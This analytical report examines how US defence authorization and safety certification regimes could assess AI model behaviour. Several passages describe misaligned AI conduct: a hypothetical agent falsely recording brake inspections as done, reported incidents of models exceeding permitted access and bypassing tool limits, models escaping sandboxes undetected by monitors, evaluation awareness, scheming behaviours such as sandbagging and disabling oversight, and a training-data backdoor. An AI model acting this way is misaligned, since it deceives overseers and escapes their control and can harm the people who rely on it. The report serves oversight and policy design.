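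None of the seven steps requires anyone to check whether the assistant's answers are right. Federal law defines integrity as protection against the improper modification or destruction of information. A system therefore loses integrity if an intruder alters a torque value in its stored manuals, but not if an untampered model reads the correct manual and gives the wrong value, even though the mechanic will tighten the bolt incorrectly in both cases. Separate Pentagon rules on test and evaluation cover whether a system does its job.

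### How the Pentagon fits AI models into the process

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (14 July 2025) adapts the process to AI. Its scope section says it "does not establish AI system performance expectations". For those, it refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, published by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, and to the use cases of each component (an armed service, agency or other body within the department). The guide is advisory and supplements binding rules, and components choose which of its suggested controls suit their system.

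The guide divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, which is the hardware or cloud service that hosts the model. Only the infrastructure layer needs an ATO. The model goes through a shorter process called "Assess Only", which the Pentagon uses for software and components too small to count as systems. For the repair assistant, the team would check that nobody has tampered with the model, review the code, scan for known vulnerabilities and list the software components. The results go into the infrastructure's authorization package, and the authorizing official makes one decision about the whole system.

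Most of the dangers in the guide involve an attacker who poisons the training data, sends queries to reconstruct the model, or crafts inputs to mislead it. The guide also lists bias, degradation and drift as threats to a model in use. A model can drift without an attacker, performing worse as the world departs from its training data. The security track therefore covers some unintended behaviour, much as the FDA's security assessments cover accidental misuse. The guide sets no threshold for unacceptable bias or drift.

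The authorizing official also receives evidence about the model's performance. After hardening the model against attack, the team must test whether it performs "within accepted parameters", and the results belong in the authorization package. Under the guide, authorizing officials are "not responsible for model performance", but the test results should inform their decisions about risk.

Suppose the repair assistant answers 3% of test questions wrongly and mechanics ask it 2,000 questions a day. It would give 60 wrong answers a day, some of them about brakes. Even if every security control were in place and working, the authorizing official could refuse to authorize it, because the decision concerns risk to people and operations in general. The official could also sign, on the view that accuracy is the programme's responsibility. The guide permits either choice. For security, however, it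 specifies that if scans find serious weaknesses the team cannot fix before deployment, the official must either withhold the authorization or justify the deployment in writing. The guide has no such instruction for poor test scores. A military aircraft would also need an airworthiness approval from a second official, but the repair assistant needs no equivalent approval.

The guide has something like the interface rule for nuclear plants. When engineers change the infrastructure to fix a security weakness, the team needs to retest the model to check that the change has not harmed it. The team should also scan for vulnerabilities whenever it adds a model. But adding a model to an approved system usually requires no new authorization, although the authorizing official has the final say and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new decision. If the Army replaced the assistant's model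 with a newer one and left its connections alone, a cybersecurity team might find no change in security risk even though every answer could be different. The FDA's lighter treatment of new algorithms in medical devices has a similar weakness.

Monitoring has the same limitation. The guide calls for detecting deviations from "expected, trained behavior", which would include both attacks and sudden rises in wrong answers. It leaves the thresholds to the Chief Digital and AI Officer and the system's owners, who will probably have to set them later. In some cases an official may accept the risk of not monitoring, with a written justification.

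### The new construct and NIST's overlays

On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which reorganizes the process around continuous monitoring. Its five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operate. GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* lists its ten principles, which include automation, critical controls, training and the reuse of other organizations' assessments. All ten concern cybersecurity, and the one on assessments is about tests against threats, so the test phase does not fill the gap on behaviour.

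The Department of Defense's risk management construct changes when security staff look at a system. The department's chart of the process, *DOD CIO Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, shows a cybersecurity service provider reviewing the risk and validating the critical controls as part of connecting a system to the department's network. Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, told GovCIO Media & Research that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval. Thomas also said that teams could now tell technical anomalies from breaches and human error, and that systems should be able to react to an anomaly until a person steps in. Telling the causes apart would be harder with a language model, because an odd answer may come from a planted instruction or from the model's ordinary unreliability.

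Carroll considers the construct the most comprehensive reform so far but too recent to judge. It seems to suit software that runs in an established cloud service, but she doubts it will help as much with AI that runs on equipment in the field, such as a drone swarm.

In August 2025, NIST announced plans to adapt its control catalogue for AI through overlays, which are selections of existing controls adjusted for a particular kind of system, such as an AI assistant or an agent that acts on its own. The overlays should give assessors a better list of AI controls to check, but they cover only security controls.

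### Rules that examine behaviour

The Pentagon's main rules for testing how AI behaves in use are in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024). Operational testing shows whether a system works under realistic conditions. For AI, the manual requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see. Testers measure how often the system does its tasks correctly and how often it does something unintended. They also examine whether users can predict what it will do, notice when it goes wrong and step in. They must record emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected patterns that nobody programmed.

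Unlike the authorization process, the manual covers failures and attacks in one test programme. The test plan must address both accidental errors in the input data and deliberate poisoning, and the tests include attempts to deceive the model or extract information from it. Program managers must also specify in advance what would trigger new tests after the system is fielded, which would help with the repair assistant, whose model was replaced.

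However, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, such as one that spots cracks in photographs of an axle. The Pentagon intends to include generative AI and reinforcement learning once it has mature test procedures. The repair assistant is a language model, so the manual doesn't cover it, even though it can fail in many more ways than the crack detector.

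The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing while developers are still building a system. It explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in input can matter, and developers change the configuration quickly. A good result on one test may therefore reveal little about the next case. The guidebook recommends bringing testers in early, using mathematical proofs where possible, and testing whether people trust a system as much as it deserves. It leaves detailed treatment of generative AI to later editions.

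The Pentagon treats security testing more formally than testing of AI behaviour. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since 25 February 2026, prescribes procedures for cyber testing during development. Test teams have only the guidebook's advice for testing AI behaviour at that stage.

The rule with the broadest reach is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01, which took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that components must determine the risks of each AI use and how to reduce them. Before deployment, they must verify that the performance benchmarks and risk-reduction measures are sufficient, and afterwards they must keep monitoring the benchmarks. The instruction would cover the repair assistant if the Army treats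 it as an AI-enabled capability. But the component decides what counts as sufficient, and it is usually also the organization that wants the system.

The instruction also has rules for software that AI helps to write. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it for safety implications, logical errors and security weaknesses, so one review covers both safety and security. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function.

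Components may not have good benchmarks to use. DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had asked companies for benchmarks specific to government work and for an evaluation harness, software that runs models through a set of tests. The project, MYSTIC DEPOT, is a joint effort with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It would help components compare new models as they come out, but someone would still have to decide what score is good enough for brake repairs.

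Components also have little time. Under the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), the leaders of fast-track projects must show progress to the deputy secretary every month, and the first users must demonstrate the results within six months. One of these projects concerns the rapid and secure deployment of AI agents. A project leader who has to set a benchmark and meet a six-month deadline has a reason to set the benchmark low.

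The defence act for fiscal 2026 is meant to make assessment more uniform. Section 1533 requires a cross-functional team to write a framework for assessing AI models across the department. The team was due to be set up by 1 June 2026 and the framework is due by 1 June 2027, so components may have to rely on their own benchmarks for some time. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI systems, and section 1513 calls for security requirements that AI contractors must meet.

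### Which rules can stop a deployment

| Rule | What it examines | Language models | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Management Framework | Security | Covered | Yes: a system may not operate without an authorization |
| AI tailoring guide | Security, with performance results as background | Covered | Only through the authorizing official |
| Manual 5000.101 | Behaviour in realistic use | Excluded | None in the manual itself |
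| Developmental testing guidebook | Behaviour during development | Mostly left to later editions | None, because it is advice |
| Instruction 8430.01 | Benchmarks and risks for each AI use | Covered | The component has to hold back a system that it finds insufficient |
| Section 1533 of the defence act | AI models across the department | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |

Section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code also bars major weapon programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they have completed initial operational testing. The law requires the tests and a report on the results, but not a good result, so a commander or a minister could still decide to buy a system that performed badly. Small programmes and bought-in software usually fall below the law's threshold.

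The review of autonomous weapons comes closest to an approval of how an AI system behaves. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review certain weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before fielding. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether tests show that the weapon will work as its commanders expect. The AI tailoring guide requires programmes to follow the directive as well as the security process, so such a weapon needs both a security authorization and a favourable review. Software that only advises people, such as the repair assistant, does not need this review.

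### Reviews of commercial models

In 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with companies to put commercial models on its classified networks. Each of these networks needs its own authorization, but an authorized system can usually add another model without a new one. Whether a model's behaviour is examined may therefore depend on whether the authorizing official counts it as part of the risk.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for a voluntary review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A good result does not authorize any agency to use the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also tests models by agreement with their developers. It concentrates on dangers to national security, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. An authorizing official would learn more from such tests about what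 a malicious user could do with a model than about how often the model misleads honest users.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress for stronger powers, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That approval would be closer to a type certificate than to an ATO, because one decision would cover a product for all its users. An agency would still have to authorize its own system and decide whether a model that was safe enough to release was also reliable enough for the job.

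### How long an authorization takes

Carroll searched public sources and the government's internal repositories for baseline data on how long authorizations take. She found none for the whole process or for any single stage. People in the process also start counting at different points. Program managers count from contract award, authorizing officials from the day they receive a complete package, and contractors from the day they receive clear requirements. An authorizing official and a program manager could therefore correctly report 60 days and two years for the same project.

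Without data, Carroll relied on government documents, earlier research and the accounts of people who had been through the process. The most specific figures come from an internal survey of 20 projects by a cybersecurity firm that carries out such assessments. The process took up to 36 months, as long as an authorization can last, and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for passwords or access to official portals. Because the survey covers only one firm's projects, it shows that long delays happen but not how common they are.

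Her analysis suggests that first-time applicants lose much of their time before anyone examines the system. They have to find an official with the right authority, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen. Each official may use different forms and care about different controls, often without publishing them. Some applicants go "authorizing official shopping", looking for one who has time, asks for less paperwork or applies a less strict assessment. This weakens the security track because the choice of official can affect the result.

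Expertise is also scarce. Assessors reviewing cloud services with no physical hardware of their own have asked for hardware documents. Carroll argues that judging a model's training data and the limits of its decisions takes entirely different skills from completing an authorization package. The Pentagon's rules require an authorizing official to have relevant expertise in a system's technology, but one official with only a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems.

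Delays in authorization can lead to deaths as well as higher costs. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software faults while fixes for known problems waited for authorization. This is one person's account, without details that could be checked. If it is accurate, a security approval held up a safety fix, as with the autopilot error.

Carroll's main explanation is that authorizing officials answer for breaches but not for delays, so it is safest for them to request more documents. She recommends publishing each official's authority and critical controls, having the services accept one another's authorizations by default, and replacing much of the checklist with automated AI red teams that continuously probe a system for weaknesses. She acknowledges that people may trust the automated results too much. These red teams would also look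 for ways to break in, so they would add little evidence about mistakes a model makes when no one is attacking it.

Congress has already changed the incentives through Section 1521 of the 2026 defence act, which requires department-wide time limits, a way to appeal against delays, written reasons for delays and a report to Congress twice a year. Carroll calls it the only reform that makes officials accountable for slowness, though it is unclear how strictly the Pentagon will apply it. The reports could also provide some of the missing data. But under the new rules, an official who held up the repair assistant because of its 60 wrong answers a day would have to justify the delay in writing, without a performance standard to cite.

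## How far do these methods fit AI models?

The repair assistant learned its behaviour in training rather than from rules written by engineers. Certification was developed for machines and programs that people design piece by piece. Regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power have begun to adapt certification to software that learns, mostly for components much narrower than a language model.

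### Components that learn from data

In machine learning, a developer chooses a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm changes them until the program's outputs match a set of examples. A crack detector might learn from 50,000 photographs of axles that inspectors have marked as cracked or sound.

Aviation engineers normally break down requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system and then for each program. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a trained model's behaviour may be hard to describe fully in this way, because it depends on the data and the learning process. EASA therefore wants applicants to explain how they selected, labelled and protected the data, and to show that the model performs well enough across its operational domain, meaning the conditions in which they intend to use it.

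EASA proposed detailed specifications along these lines on 10 November 2025, presenting them as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's September paper does not list this second proposal among the agency's recent work.

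The matching technical standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed how well existing aerospace standards suit machine learning. The committee then started on a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting that August, gave June 2026 as the publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, so the first edition probably won't settle how to certify systems that use it.

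In the United States, work on certifying machine learning in aircraft is mainly at the stage of research and standards. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report in the national transport library, describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning confidently for uses such as collision avoidance. The report came out in June 2026, but its research ended in September 2024.

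Device makers want to retrain their products as new data arrive, but a significant change normally needs a new submission. The FDA lets them submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the benefits and risks to patients. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes and sets out when a change still needs a new submission, according to a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

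Suppose a program flags bleeding in brain scans from two makes of scanner. The plan lets the company retrain the program for a third make and release it to hospitals if the new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in 400 test scans and does no worse on the first two makes. If the company also wants the program to detect tumours, it has to apply again.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft, and the agency had earlier listed the final version among the lower priorities on its guidance agenda.

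Nuclear regulators have gone no further than principles. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. Its 27 pages cover, among other topics, how to manage AI according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*). The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that any later rules would go through each agency's usual process (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024).

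| Document | Latest status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposed in November 2025 | None until EASA adopts them |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Voluntary standard that authorities may accept |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, August 2025 | Guidance not binding, but the manufacturer must keep to an authorized plan |
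| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, with a final version planned for fiscal 2027 | None |
| Joint nuclear paper | Published in September 2024 | None |

### Which track examines learned behaviour

Safety certifiers do most of the work of assessing AI models, and security specialists deal with tampering. EASA wants a clear link between the evidence on a model and the aircraft's safety assessment. The FDA judges a change control plan by whether the device will remain safe and effective. EUROCAE's working group is writing a separate report on information security for AI, due on the same day as ED-324. This repeats the division between DO-178C and DO-326A. In its 2025 draft, the FDA treats accuracy across groups of patients as a matter of validation and poisoned training data as a matter of cybersecurity.

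The nuclear paper combines safety and security more closely. It has chapters on using existing safety and security engineering principles and on documenting AI safety and security, according to a World Institute for Nuclear Security briefing (WINS, 2024). Combining them is easier in a paper of principles than in a rule, where someone has to decide which inspector checks what.

The two tracks are most likely to miss problems in the training data. Suppose a careless contractor mislabels 500 of the 50,000 axle photographs, with the errors scattered at random. The crack detector becomes slightly less accurate, which an ordinary test would show. A saboteur could instead relabel 500 photographs of cracked axles that all carry a small paint mark, so that the detector learns to pass any axle with the mark. If none of the test photographs has the mark, the score looks normal. A good score on the safety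 test is therefore almost no evidence that the data are free of poisoning.

A change control plan has the same weakness. Anyone who can slip scans into the retraining set can alter a device already in hospitals through a change the FDA authorized in advance. The manufacturer's security analysts would have to treat the supply of new scans as an attack route, even if the device's connections stay the same.

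### What safety certification takes for granted

Safety engineers recognize a failure by comparing what a component did with its specified function. The reactor's valve must close within a set number of seconds. The crack detector also has one function, although nobody wrote down how it should recognize a crack. A general-purpose model has no such function when its developer releases it, because customers will use it for translation, programming, medical questions and much else. The Army can supply one by deciding that the assistant answers questions from the repair manuals. This limits what mechanics should ask, but the same model can still produce advice on medicines or a forged letter. The specification would also have to list what the assistant must never do. Unlike the valve's list, which is short, this one has no obvious end because the assistant can write any text.

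Traceability is harder still. DO-178C requires developers to trace source code to the requirements it serves. The developer of a language model could do this for the code that runs it, but that code does little more than multiply and add the weights. A single question might run every line and so satisfy the coverage requirement for level C, yet tell the tester almost nothing about the next answer. No reviewer can trace each of billions of weights to a requirement. EASA's approach relies instead on evidence about the data, which works for photographs that inspectors can look at again. But developers train general-purpose models on far more text than any team could review, then change their behaviour further with reinforcement learning.

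Safety engineers cannot estimate failure rates for ordinary software either, so the need for such estimates is a weaker objection to using these methods for AI than it first appears. Suppose testers put 3,000 questions to an improved repair assistant and find no wrong answers. They can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000, which could still mean two wrong answers a day if it handles 2,000 questions daily. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 10 million flight hours, the limit for a hazardous failure condition, they would need 30 million hours without a failure. Aviation relies on careful development instead, but nobody has comparable experience of which training practices make AI behave reliably.

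Approvals also depend on a stable configuration, but a company that supplies a model through a cloud service may replace it several times a year. Even with the same weights, the assistant will answer differently if the Army rewrites its standing instructions, adds a manual or connects it to another program. Change control plans work well for the brain scan program because the manufacturer can list the changes and test each one. A new version of a general-purpose model can change every answer at once, so the plan would have to cover everything the model does.

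Finally, tests must resemble use. For the crack detector, testers can collect photographs in rain, in poor light and from each type of camera. EASA has funded research on how to show that a data set is complete and representative enough. But mechanics can type anything, and a model that browses the web will reach pages no tester has seen. Unlike a valve, a model can also behave differently in a test because the test looks like one, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

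### Harm without a fault or an intruder

Suppose the Army turns the repair assistant into an agent that can order parts and close work orders, and a sergeant tells it to have 12 trucks ready by Friday. Two trucks still need brake inspections. The agent marks the inspections as complete, and all 12 leave on time.

The safety analysts look for a failed component, but the servers ran and the model produced text as normal. Nobody had thought it necessary to require that "ready" include truthful records. The security analysts look for an intruder, but the agent used its own account, with permissions that the authorizing official had approved, so both teams could report that their part of the system worked.

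Functional safety covers this case, because the harm comes from unintended behaviour, but most of its methods start from a fault. STPA fits best, because its analysts ask whether a command could be dangerous before they ask what might cause it, but they would still have to think of this particular command. The security track addresses a partly similar case, the insider. A nuclear plant's design basis threat includes an employee helping the attackers, and the usual defences limit what one account can do alone, for example by requiring a mechanic's signature on every inspection. But these defences are designed for a person who has a motive and whom an employer can vet, and Pentagon guidance on AI security concentrates on attackers who tamper with a model.

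*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data, and getting around the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

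Anthropic considered those cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

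These cases are not purely model failures, because people made the configuration mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a case that a configuration mistake does not explain. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking were off.

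Deriving a failure rate from these reports is difficult. Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The figures differ partly because about 98% of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little opportunity to affect anyone outside. Safety engineers count failures per hour or, as with the reactor's valve, per demand. There is no agreed definition of a demand on a general-purpose model, so a developer and a critic could quote different but correct figures from the same events.

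### Process evidence, limits on use and monitoring

Defenders of certification can reply that regulators have always had to approve products whose failure rates nobody could measure. Aviation authorities accept software based on evidence of how carefully it was developed. Designers limit what a doubtful component can do, as with the insulin pump's dose limit, and manufacturers and authorities monitor products in service and order repairs. On this view, regulators could approve AI the same way, by examining how it was trained, restricting how it is used and monitoring the results.

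The reply is convincing for narrow uses, and EASA's approach largely follows it. The agency wants the effort to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. The repair assistant would be in that position if mechanics checked every torque value against the printed manual. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much. If the assistant gives 60 wrong answers a day and mechanics catch 90% of them, six a day still reach a vehicle.

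For models that act on their own, each substitute is weaker than in the older fields. Anthropic's Risk Report is the nearest thing to process evidence. Like a safety case, it argues from eight numbered claims to a conclusion about the risk of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developers did not intend. Some claims rest on experience with earlier models and on the training methods. One concerns deliberately engineered misalignment, so the report also covers part of the security track. The claims come with judgements such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" instead of the rates an engineer would want.

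METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited abilities no longer holds once those abilities grow, and Anthropic concedes in the Risk Report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. The review was also a lighter check than certification. Jurkovic and his co-authors worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the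 report. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but it had the right to veto publication, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot veto the FAA's findings.

How reliable a limit on use is depends on what enforces it. A hard-wired switch keeps the aircraft's loading port disconnected in flight whatever the software does. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the limit was only a statement that the model had no internet access, and the statement was false. A physically isolated network would have been more like the switch. But isolation also makes an agent much less useful, so the organization that wants the agent will often prefer a weaker limit.

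AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers commonly use one model to review another's actions, and often its written reasoning too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

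One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, because a monitor then has less to read. Under this condition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take about six, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In another test, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

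The 45% figure overstates the danger in one respect, because it excludes runs in which the model refused. Refusals made up 64% of all the model's runs. If they were equally common in that sandbox, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The tested version also lacked its usual safeguards, and the researchers had asked it to escape, so the test measured ability, not how often a model would escape unprompted. A regulator would need both measures, as in the NRC's probabilistic risk assessments.

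The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so it is worth having. But it is harder to assign it a fixed failure rate in a safety analysis. The insulin pump's analysts could assume that the dose limit fails one time in 100 as long as the pump's design stays the same. A monitor's failure rate also depends on the model it watches, so it would need to be measured again each time the developer replaced that model.

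## How could behavioural assessment be added to AI authorization?

To add behavioural assessment to AI authorization, a government would have to decide who tests how a model acts, who can refuse to authorize it because of the results, and which changes require a new test. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and the military have each settled these questions differently for safety and security. The four designs for AI below are inferences from their answers, though researchers, officials and members of Congress have proposed parts of them.

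### A new model with more permissions

In this invented example, an Army intelligence unit runs an assistant on a classified network, where it writes 1,000 summaries of reports a day for 200 analysts. Officers check each summary before it goes out. Ten of the summaries (1%) include something the reader is not cleared to see. The officers catch nine of them, so one summary a day reaches the wrong reader.

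The contractor then replaces the model with a newer version that makes this mistake in only 0.3% of summaries. Because of this improvement, the unit also lets the new version add classification markings to unmarked paragraphs and send summaries straight to analysts. The assistant makes three mistakes a day instead of ten, but nobody checks its work any more, so the number of leaks triples.

Under the Pentagon's current rules, this change could go through with only a security check, unless the authorizing official treated the extra permissions as a change in risk. The security team would confirm that the assistant's account has only the permissions the unit granted, but no rule requires the team to count faulty summaries.

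### What to test, and when

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) recommends what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should test. The memorandum, written for Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, starts from two principles the Pentagon had already adopted. A model should be reliable, meaning it dependably does what it is designed to do and avoids undesirable acts. It should also be governable, meaning people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

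Their main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and hides the fact. They recommend two kinds of test:

- Scheming evaluations look for eight behaviours: disabling oversight, copying itself to another computer, deliberately underperforming, sabotage, secretly passing on information, gaming a performance measure, secretly gaining access to restricted tools, and lying.
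- Control evaluations test the restrictions around the model. People play the part of a misaligned model and try to get past the monitoring, approval steps and access limits. The results are useful only if these people are at least as good at it as the model could be, and if the restrictions work as well in real use as in the test.

Agencies would run both kinds of test in a controlled setting during development, then repeat them under realistic conditions. The realistic tests would start with low-stakes work on unclassified information, such as document automation, and gradually move to more sensitive tasks. A model that behaved worryingly would go back to the developmental testers.

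The agency would write acceptable failure rates into its test plan before testing starts, then compare the results with them. The acceptable rate could be zero for some uses, such as warfighting. It should also depend on the circumstances. An agency might tolerate some scheming when testers gave the model a hidden goal and pushed it to pursue it, but none when the model developed the goal by itself. Setting the rates in advance would make it harder for an official with a deadline to call any result good enough.

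Pistillo and Stix leave the numbers blank in their sample wording. They acknowledge that researchers are not close to a precise threshold for scheming, so the rates can only identify results that are clearly intolerable. The intelligence unit's assistant could also pass all eight scheming tests and still leak three summaries a day through ordinary errors. The unit would need to test for those errors separately, on its own kind of work.

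### What Congress has ordered

Congress took up some of these ideas in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) connects the act's security provisions, sections 1512 and 1513, to misalignment, because an attacker could cause misalignment by poisoning a model's training data. Apollo considers section 1533, on assessing AI models, a close match for one of its priorities. It also welcomes section 1535, which creates a committee on future AI that must identify safeguards for human decision-making, and section 6603, which calls for testing standards in the intelligence agencies.

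Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations, expects the section to make oversight of military AI last. The legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, are more cautious. The assessment framework must cover both performance and security, but Congress set no performance thresholds and left important terms undefined. The Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, while companies release new models many times a year. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, so the intelligence unit's assistant, with 200, would not qualify. The researchers warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

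### Four designs

The table sets out how the four designs would work. Every entry is an inference from the precedent named beside it.

| Design | Precedent | Who gathers evidence | Who signs | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural requirements inside the security authorization | FDA device approval, in reverse | Security assessors, using the contractor's tests | The authorizing official | A change that could affect security |
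| Separate assessment, one decision | Civil aviation | A behaviour team and a security team, each with its own standard | One official, who needs both results | A significant change to the approved system |
| Second approval | Military aircraft | Two teams, each working for its own official | Two officials | A change to the configuration that either official approved |
| Interface rule | Section 73.58 for nuclear plants | The staff planning the change, with reviewers from the other track | Nobody new | Any change, even a temporary one, before it takes effect |

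### Behavioural requirements inside the security authorization

The FDA brought security into a safety decision because an attacker can make a device unsafe. An authorizing official could similarly consider a model's behaviour in a security decision, because a misbehaving model can expose or damage the system it runs in. This would need no new official, and the existing one already has the power to refuse authorization.

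*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report break-ins and thefts, as well as evasions of safeguards and actions a model took unprompted. The companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report worrying behaviour after discovering that it was material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate and complete. An authorizing official would learn more from these reports, but would still need a standard for judging them.

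*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people who test a system by trying to break in should also observe what its AI does, including the tools it uses and the actions it takes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would use evidence of behaviour while an agent is running, because an agent can begin to act badly even if its model, settings and permissions have not changed. A written policy would determine whether that evidence should reduce the agent's authority, affect a single action or have no effect. The intelligence unit's policy could, for instance, block the assistant from sending a doubtful summary but let it continue writing others.

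The government is also giving security agencies much of the testing work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The NSA is also taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing of commercial models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

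The precedents suggest that this design would miss harms that do not look like security problems. The FDA asks whether a device is safe and effective, which is broad enough to include security, whereas a security authorization is normally about confidentiality, integrity and availability. Assessors would have a reason to look for the assistant's leaks, because they count as a loss of confidentiality. But if the new model reported that a convoy was moving north when it was moving south, the mistake would normally fall outside the security assessment, like the repair assistant's wrong torque value. The White House's memorandum defines AI security by the same three properties and defines reliability separately.

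If the contractor replaced the model without adding permissions, security staff could also conclude that little had changed, as can happen when a medical device gets a new algorithm.

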